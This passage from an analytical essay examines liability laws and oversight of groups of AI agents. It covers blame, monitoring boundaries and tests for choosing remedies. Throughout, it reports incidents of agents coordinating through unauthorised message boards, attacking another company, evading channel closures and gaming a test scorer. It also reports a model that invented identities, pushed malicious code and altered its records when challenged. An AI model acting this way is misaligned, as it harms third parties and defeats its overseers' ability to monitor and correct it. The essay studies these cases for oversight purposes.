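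California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) illustrates the difficulty AB 316 addresses by contrasting drafting an email, where the user reads the text before sending it, with asking an agent to book a cheap flight, where the agent may compare prices and enter payment details without further human input. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper that concludes autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap. AB 316 applies this principle without deciding whether the AI is an agent. A company also could not defend itself by arguing that its agents had organised themselves,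 although it could argue that another company's agents caused the harm.

Legislators in New York and Rhode Island have proposed further rules on AI liability. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI, if the same conduct by a human would have been a tort (a civil wrong). A court would compare the system's conduct with a human standard without having to find that the system had a mind. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software and makes it easier to get compensation for harm from defective products. But it covers only products on the market, so it leaves the same gap as the AI Act for models that a company never releases.

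By the end of August 2026, 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI asking for information about the attack, and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had issued a subpoena. These are demands for an account, not findings of fault. Van de Poel and Sand argue that such a demand requires only a reasonable suspicion that the other party had control. If you suddenly slap someone during a conversation, they may fairly ask why, even if it turns out you had a seizure. Van de Poel and Sand add that you might then still have to help the person you hurt, which is a remedial responsibility without blame.

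### Whether strict duties discourage disclosure and testing

The main objection to such duties is that they could make companies less willing to look for problems. Anthropic found its own models' intrusions because it chose to review old tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organisations affected had not detected anything. If Anthropic had expected every discovery to lead to a lawsuit, it might not have reviewed the tests, and those two organisations might never have learned of the intrusions. Strict duties might also discourage tests like ExploitGym, which help developers find out what a model can do before criminals do.

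This objection has some force, but how much depends on the liability rule. When a company is liable only for recklessness or negligence, knowing about a danger can make its position worse, which gives it a reason not to find out. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments as a defence, but a record of an ignored warning would help the other side. Under strict liability, a company is liable regardless of what it knew, so looking for dangers does not add to its liability and can reduce accidents. It still has an incentive to conceal accidents, and probably a stronger one than under the other rules.

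Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by punishing silence more severely than the incident itself. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run scheme within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, though the scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could reduce fines for companies that report promptly, while leaving victims free to claim the cost of repairs. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests, which makes filing one less embarrassing, but other companies learn less from a confidential report than from a detailed public one. Hugging Face's chief executive wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

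Scholars also disagree about whether strict liability would help victims. Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that it can deter physical harm better than negligence under certain conditions, including that insurers can cover the remaining risk. He proposes a federal compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, replies that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth, which would leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. This disagreement is about who should pay for injuries, and it gives little reason to oppose duties to stop dangerous agents, warn those affected and keep records, which usually cost much less than compensation.

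Duties to pause are the most likely to interfere with useful testing, and the extent depends largely on how quickly staff can check an alert. A laboratory that can do so in half an hour loses little by pausing, whereas one that needs a week has a strong reason to ignore its alarms. The company therefore controls much of the disruption, and can reduce it by keeping better logs and running smaller tests.

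## Whether oversight can leave agency unsettled

Most of the laws on AI agents apply without anyone deciding whether a group of agents is itself an agent. But oversight also requires choosing what to monitor, judging which remedy will last and deciding whether anybody deserves blame, and some of these choices might depend heavily on what kind of thing the group is.

The simplest argument for leaving the question open is that a fact matters to a decision only if changing it would change the decision. Suppose hundreds of AI agents are deleting a hospital's records, and nobody knows whether together they form a group agent. Whether or not they do, the company running them must end the runs and the hospital must restore its records. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* uses a similar test from the philosopher William James, who asked whether a disputed distinction made any practical difference.

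Settling whether a collective can be an agent could also take a very long time. Fourie recalls that after the Second World War some writers held the German people collectively responsible for Nazi atrocities, and that H. D. Lewis replied in 1948 that only individuals act and are responsible for their actions. Philosophers still disagree about this, but a group of AI agents can do serious damage within hours.

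There is also little doubt that the duty-holders are agents. Velasquez denies that a company literally has intentions, but if he is right, its duties only move to its directors and staff, whose agency nobody doubts.

This argument works wherever both answers lead to the same decision. To see whether they always do, it helps to divide oversight into five decisions:

- Action: who must stop the agents and repair the damage now?
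- Trigger: what event obliges them to act?
- Unit: which agents, messages and machines should they watch as a single thing?
- Blame and standing: does anyone deserve blame, and does anyone owe the collective anything?
- Lasting remedy: which measure will keep the harm from coming back?

### Who must act, and when

Whether a collective is an agent might seem to affect who must act. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares the designer of an AI system with a parent, who helps shape a child but is not normally responsible for what the child does as an adult. If a collective became a responsible agent in its own right, its operator might claim to have no more duty to remedy the harm it causes than parents have when their adult child commits a burglary.

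The comparison concerns responsibility for past conduct and works less well for duties to intervene. Parents no longer control their adult children, but an operator can still end its agents' runs. Employers are a closer match, since they must supervise their staff even though the staff are responsible adults. List also thinks that people keep responsibility according to the part they played, whether they knowingly operated the system, authorised it as an owner or regulator, or designed it. He argues that making an AI system a legal person would no more absolve those people than a company's legal status absolves its directors. Fourie likewise regards legal agency for AI as a possible addition to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers, not a substitute for it.

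When nobody can find the operator, the authorities may need something else to act against. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and, if the owners do not come forward to meet a claim, have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the debt. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that this rule exists because ships can do great harm while their owners are far away or hidden, and does not depend on whether ships are conscious. The paper suggests that courts could similarly seize an ownerless agent's funds or "arrest" its software. This would work better for one long-lived agent with its own money than for several hundred short-lived agents with none.

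Oversight can also be triggered without settling whether a group of AIs is an agent, because the group's effects, scale and communication can be observed without knowing what it believes or wants. The reporting laws mostly rely on effects, which are the easiest to prove but appear late. A trigger based on scale, such as a hundred agents from one operator contacting the same outside service, can apply earlier, but it would also catch a hundred AI personal assistants trying to buy tickets for the same concert.

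Communication between agents can give the earliest warning. OpenAI found that unauthorised contact often began when one agent left a note in a shared system as a memory aid, and other agents found it and realised they could collaborate there. A useful trigger would therefore be any note that an agent leaves where agents on other tasks can read it. The trigger would have to exclude channels that operators set up for agents to talk to one another, as OpenAI does in some of its systems.

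Some groups would still escape it, because agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had agents play a guessing game with no direct communication and only minimal feedback on the group's performance. Giving each agent a persona made the agents differ from one another in stable ways. When the instructions also told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions became complementary. Riedl detected this by using information theory to find structure in the group's behaviour that the agents' individual behaviour did not explain, without attributing human-like thought to any of them. A trigger based on effects is therefore still needed as a backstop.

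### The unit to watch

Monitoring is harder to separate from questions about the group, because whoever does it must know which agents belong to the group. An alert that "the collective has doubled in size" is useless until someone has specified its members. It was unclear which agents belonged to the July group.

But people can draw a boundary around something that isn't an agent. Meteorologists name tropical storms, track them across an ocean and have rules for when one begins and ends, although nobody thinks a storm has aims. Epidemiologists decide who counts as part of an outbreak by symptoms, place and date. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* calls the quality needed here "addressability", meaning that people can identify something, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. Companies acquire it by registering, and the paper suggests that AI agents could do the same or use a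 cryptographic identifier. A group that nobody planned will not register itself, so whoever monitors it must name it, as meteorologists do with a storm.

An operator could watch every agent that uses a certain channel, runs on a certain model, or acts on the same target, and it doesn't have to settle on one of these boundaries. A wide boundary makes sense for monitoring, because watching too many agents usually does little harm beyond intruding on users whose private business the agents are handling. Ending the runs of a customer's uninvolved agents is more harmful, so shutdowns call for a narrower boundary.

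The right target for oversight may be the model that the agents run on rather than the group. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) criticises studies that report converging opinions among language-model agents without checking whether the agents influenced one another or only shared the same tendencies from the start. It proposes telling these apart with a perturbation test, which disturbs the system and observes how the consensus responds. The victim of a thousand identical attacks needs them to stop whether or not the attackers influenced one another. But if they didn't, an operator should watch the model they run on, because the next thousand copies will do the same.

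Someone who thinks agency matters could reply that boundaries based on channels fail as soon as a group moves. To follow the July agents from one board to the next, an operator would have needed a way to recognise them as the same group, most obviously that they were still trying to get past the same scorer. This attributes a goal to the group, but the operator uses the goal only to identify the group and can switch to another identifier, such as shared files or overlapping membership, if it stops working.

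### Blame, and what the group might be owed

A company can repair every server without anyone admitting wrongdoing. Da Silva (2024) reports in *Responsibility Gaps* that many scholars care about responsibility gaps because people have an interest in accountability and answerability, though others deny that the gaps exist or that they call for any response. Blame can also express condemnation and deter others, but a duty to repair harm does neither very well.

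In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox uses the example of the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite knowing the risk. Doctors, managers and politicians all contributed, but each may deserve fairly little blame. In his view, only the British state as a group is fully culpable for harm on that scale. Groups can acknowledge their guilt by apologising and paying compensation, and other people can fine them or be angry with them.

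Storrs-Fox then considers groups of people and AI agents. He holds that an agent is culpable for an action only if it could apply some moral understanding to that action. Like many recent writers, he thinks that current AI systems lack this understanding, so a mixed group can have it only through its human members. For the group to be culpable, its human members must also play an appropriate part in bringing about the action.

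He argues that the human members cannot be blamed as a smaller group of their own, using the example of a company's left-handed employees. They are not a group agent, since they have no goals and take no actions apart from the company's, and they would not become one if AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees.

In the July case, this suggests that even if OpenAI and its agents count as one mixed group, the group was probably not culpable for the decision to attack Hugging Face, because no person took part in that decision. The group could still be culpable for decisions its staff made, such as resuming the tests in July, soon after agents had caused an outage. Storrs-Fox proposes requiring AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups, with people in the right positions. This forward-looking duty would be unusual, because part of its purpose is to ensure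 that somebody deserves the blame if things go wrong.

Blame therefore seems to require settling the question of agency in a way that repair does not. Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on one's conception of AI agency. It is either the problem of many hands, in which many people each contributed a little, or that of collective agents that can themselves be responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The second term suggests that a failure of control may deserve attention of its own, whatever anyone decides about responsibility.

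A verdict on blame can usually wait longer than a repair, though the delay has costs. The inquiry into the contaminated blood published its final report in 2024, decades after the infections, when many of the victims had already died. Postponing the verdict is reasonable only if the evidence survives. List supports a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would continuously record what a system senses and does internally, like an aircraft's flight recorder. An operator that wipes the agents' storage to stop them should copy it first, because it may hold the best evidence of how the group made its decisions.

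Deterrence gives less reason to blame the group itself. A fine can change how a company behaves because the company will still exist next year and wants to keep its money. The July agents had no money, and most of their runs ended before anyone could have punished them. But if an AI firm had its own funds and a long future, it would be worth finding out whether the firm is fit to bear responsibility.

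List thinks that some AI systems could be moral agents. He argues that electronic hardware does not in principle prevent a system from having moral judgment, knowledge and control, and suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social. But he wrote in 2021 that there was still a big gap between having goals and being a moral agent.

He proposes regulation that would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if there is evidence that the system itself is fit to be held responsible, or if its legal representatives take on full responsibility for what it does. Assets, guarantees or insurance would back whichever of them is liable. Where a system can't become a responsible agent but society still wants to use it, he suggests strict liability for its owners or operators. He wants to prevent people from escaping the consequences of a risky decision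 by handing it to a machine and pointing to the machine's autonomy.

Only the condition about the system's own fitness requires deciding whether the system is an agent. A regulator unsure about a borderline collective could insist on the transfer of responsibility. However, somebody has to apply for a licence, and nobody applies on behalf of a group that forms by accident. The licence would have to make each operator responsible for whatever its agents do together, including things the operator never intended.

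The decision also depends on whether shutting a group down could wrong it. List thinks agency doesn't settle this, because mattering morally in one's own right requires consciousness, or at least the potential for it. A university can own buildings and sign contracts, but it has these rights because they help it serve people. On this view, an operator could delete a collective without wronging it, even if the collective were a fully responsible moral agent.

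List believed that neither group agents nor the AI systems of the time were conscious, because they lacked the highly integrated processing of mammalian brains. His argument relies on a disputed theory of consciousness, and he allowed that future systems built more like brains might qualify. If the members of a collective were conscious, the operator might owe something to each of them, whether or not the group was an agent.

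Some people may think that an entity's capacities as an agent give it moral standing. List accepts that, if so, a group with capacities like ours would be entitled to a status like ours. Whether the group is an agent would then affect how we should shut it down, but hardly whether we should, since we restrain people who are attacking someone even though they have moral standing. An operator who isn't sure whether the group is an agent could pause the agents and store their records and model instead of deleting them. This would also preserve evidence, although a stored copy of a dangerous model needs guarding.

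People can also have duties towards something without making any claim about its mind. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that a community might one day feel a similar duty towards an AI that had taught its children for generations. A message board that agents built in a few days to cheat on a test has no comparable history with anyone.

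### Why agency is a poor guide to remedies

Of the five decisions, the choice of a lasting remedy is the hardest to make without settling whether the group is an agent. Closing a channel will separate agents that merely happened to share it, but a group with a goal may treat the closure as an obstacle and find a way around it, as the July agents did within days. The operator therefore seems to need to know whether the group is an agent before choosing a remedy.

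But whether a group is an agent does not reliably predict whether it will re-form after being disrupted. A thermostat meets List and Pettit's conditions for agency, yet if somebody cuts its wire to the boiler, it does nothing to restore the connection. A queue outside a bakery is hardly an agent, yet if the baker locks the front door, it will re-form at the side door because every customer still wants bread.

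Agency is hard to settle partly because "agent" has several meanings. Fourie's typology sorts agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. He regards three of the eight combinations as conventional, three as contested and two as controversial. The legal agency of a non-human collective is conventional, since every company has it, but its moral agency is contested. An AI collective is also a non-human collective, but no law has given one a company's status, so the precedent of companies shows only that lawmakers could do so.

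These distinctions are useful for blame and legal status but don't help much in predicting which remedy will last. The capacities that Fourie reports from other writers are more useful for that. Floridi and Sanders distinguish interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI systems by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each of which can be high while the others are low. The enactivists, who tie agency to the way living things maintain themselves, set a much stricter standard, and two of them conclude that current language models are not agents. An operator who accepts that conclusion may still need to know whether the group will return after an intervention.

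### Measuring agency instead of judging it

Measuring agency might help where a yes-or-no verdict does not. The predictive test of Jørgensen and colleagues is one candidate, and it is relevant to oversight because its predictions concern what happens when somebody intervenes.

Their method compares two models of the same situation. The detailed model contains every member, each responding as well as it can to the others. The simple model replaces the members with a single agent that has a single goal. Each change λ to the members, such as a tax that makes pollution less attractive to them, has a matching change ω(λ) to the single agent. The group is a collective agent if, for every change in the chosen range, a summary of what the members do after λ matches what the single agent does after ω(λ). Anything can pass as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so to count as more than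 trivially an agent, the group must also behave differently in at least some different circumstances.

Jørgensen and colleagues tried this on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. They altered the citizens' preferences, trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in five national goals, and tested the predictions on 500 new cases. The baseline predicted that pollution would stay as it was.

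| How each country decides | Prediction error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Citizens state their preferences, and payments make honesty worthwhile | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| A citizen picked at random decides | 9.3% higher |

The first result is unsurprising, because under that voting rule each country provably behaves exactly like a single agent. In the last case, the country does exactly what the citizen chosen by lot wants, so it is about as unified as it could be. The predictions fail because the model has no information about who will be chosen. An operator that cannot see which agent currently leads a group could likewise mistake a tightly controlled group for a loose crowd because of its low score.

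The score also depends on how the members reason. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would choose 1 twice. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone, and so fail the test even though they have the same goal. They pass if each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice.

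The measurement's dependence on an assumption isn't a serious problem for choosing a remedy, since an operator can use whichever assumption predicts best. The measurement also predicts what the group will do if someone changes its circumstances, which is what the operator needs to know. To be useful, the chosen range of changes would have to consist of the remedies under consideration, such as closing a channel, removing a coordinator or changing the task, because a group could respond like a single agent to small taxes on pollution but stop doing so when its members can no longer communicate.

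Another obstacle is that the method describes groups that have settled into an equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues say it does not naturally cover groups whose members are still learning and changing their strategies, and the July group was changing from day to day. The researchers also only sketch how the method would apply to language models, for instance to check that two AI systems debating before a judge are not secretly colluding.

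They do prove one result that rules out agency. Roughly, a group can be at most trivially an agent if its members' behaviour never responds to changes in how the rest of the system works and the simple model loses no information about what the members observe. This could reassure someone who runs a set of fixed scripts, but probably not someone who runs language-model agents, which respond to almost everything.

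### Testing only the properties that matter

These difficulties suggest a middle position, in which an operator leaves open whether the collective is an agent but tests for the properties that affect which remedy will work. The most relevant are persistence, adaptation and goal-directedness. An operator could test for each by running copies of the agents in an isolated environment before using them for real work.

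| Property | Test | If the group has it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Delete the shared records, start new runs and see whether a group forms again | Retrain or withdraw the model, since deleting the records is not enough |
| Adaptation | Close one channel, leave a less obvious one open and see whether the agents move | Close all the channels together, or end the runs |
| Goal-directedness | Tell the agents that their goal is already achieved or is impossible, and see whether they stop | Change the task or correct the mistaken belief behind it |

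A group can persist for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. If new runs of the same model form a group without any old files, the tendency lies in the model, and retraining is the remedy. If they form one only when they find the old files, deleting those files will work. If the group falls apart when a coordinator leaves, ending the coordinator's run may be enough. In July, a new board appeared after the rebuild had cleared the old one, which suggests that the tendency lies in the model. But later agents regained access using material left behind, so old files can matter too.

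Goal-directedness partly helps an operator, because it makes a group easier to influence. According to Greenblatt (2026), the July agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. A credible message that the scorer did not check for such cheats might have ended the project, whereas closing a channel only delayed it. No such message would stop agents draining a shared resource for forty owners with forty different goals, so the operator would need to impose quotas.

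In an invented example, an operator can close the agents' channel at a cost of 2 or withdraw the model at a cost of 30. If the channel is closed, there is a 20% chance that the agents will re-form and do harm costing 100. Without a test for whether they would re-form, the operator does better to close the channel, at an expected cost of 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22. With a perfect test, the operator would withdraw the model only when necessary, and the expected cost would fall to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6, so the test would be worth up to 14.4. A test that missed half of the groups that re-form would still be worth 7.2. But if withdrawing the model cost only 1, no test would be worth anything, because the operator would withdraw it whatever the result.

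The best reply to the middle position is that these three properties together are most of what people mean by agency. Nobody can rehearse every remedy, and in an unrehearsed situation an operator has to reason from what the group is trying to do and what it seems to believe. An operator who does this successfully is treating the group as an agent, and so has implicitly settled whether it is one.

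Whether agency has been settled depends on what one thinks agency is. Daniel Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can usefully and abundantly predict by ascribing beliefs and goals to it is, by definition, an intentional system. On his view, good enough predictions settle the matter. List regards such success as evidence of agency rather than agency itself. The middle position can accept Dennett's view without losing much, because the predictions would establish only functional agency, to some degree, for one group in the circumstances tested. They would leave open whether the group understands moral reasons or has experiences, and the operator does not need to know either to choose between closing a channel and retraining a model.

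In practice, test results may not apply to the real group. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* measured how easily 15 language models were swayed by one other agent and by a group. Models more easily swayed by one agent tended to be less easily swayed by a group (correlation −0.48), though with so few models this could be chance. Only measurements taken in groups predicted how models behaved in groups. A rehearsal with ten agents might therefore mislead an operator about how a thousand would behave, but a rehearsal with a thousand is dangerous if the isolation fails.

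The agents may also behave differently when somebody is checking on them. Fourie cites a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute about cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had not released. The model invented several identities, tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A group of such agents might well seem to disband when the operator closes a channel but continue elsewhere.

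An operator that doubts its tests, or has no time to run any, can choose the remedy that works in the worst case. This usually means ending every run and keeping the model out of use until someone has examined it. The operator can do this only if it controls all the agents. If they belong to forty companies, nobody can test the whole collective or switch it off. But if the agents are overloading a database, its owner could still close one access route for an hour to see whether the traffic stops or moves to another route, though everyone who uses the closed route would lose service for that hour.
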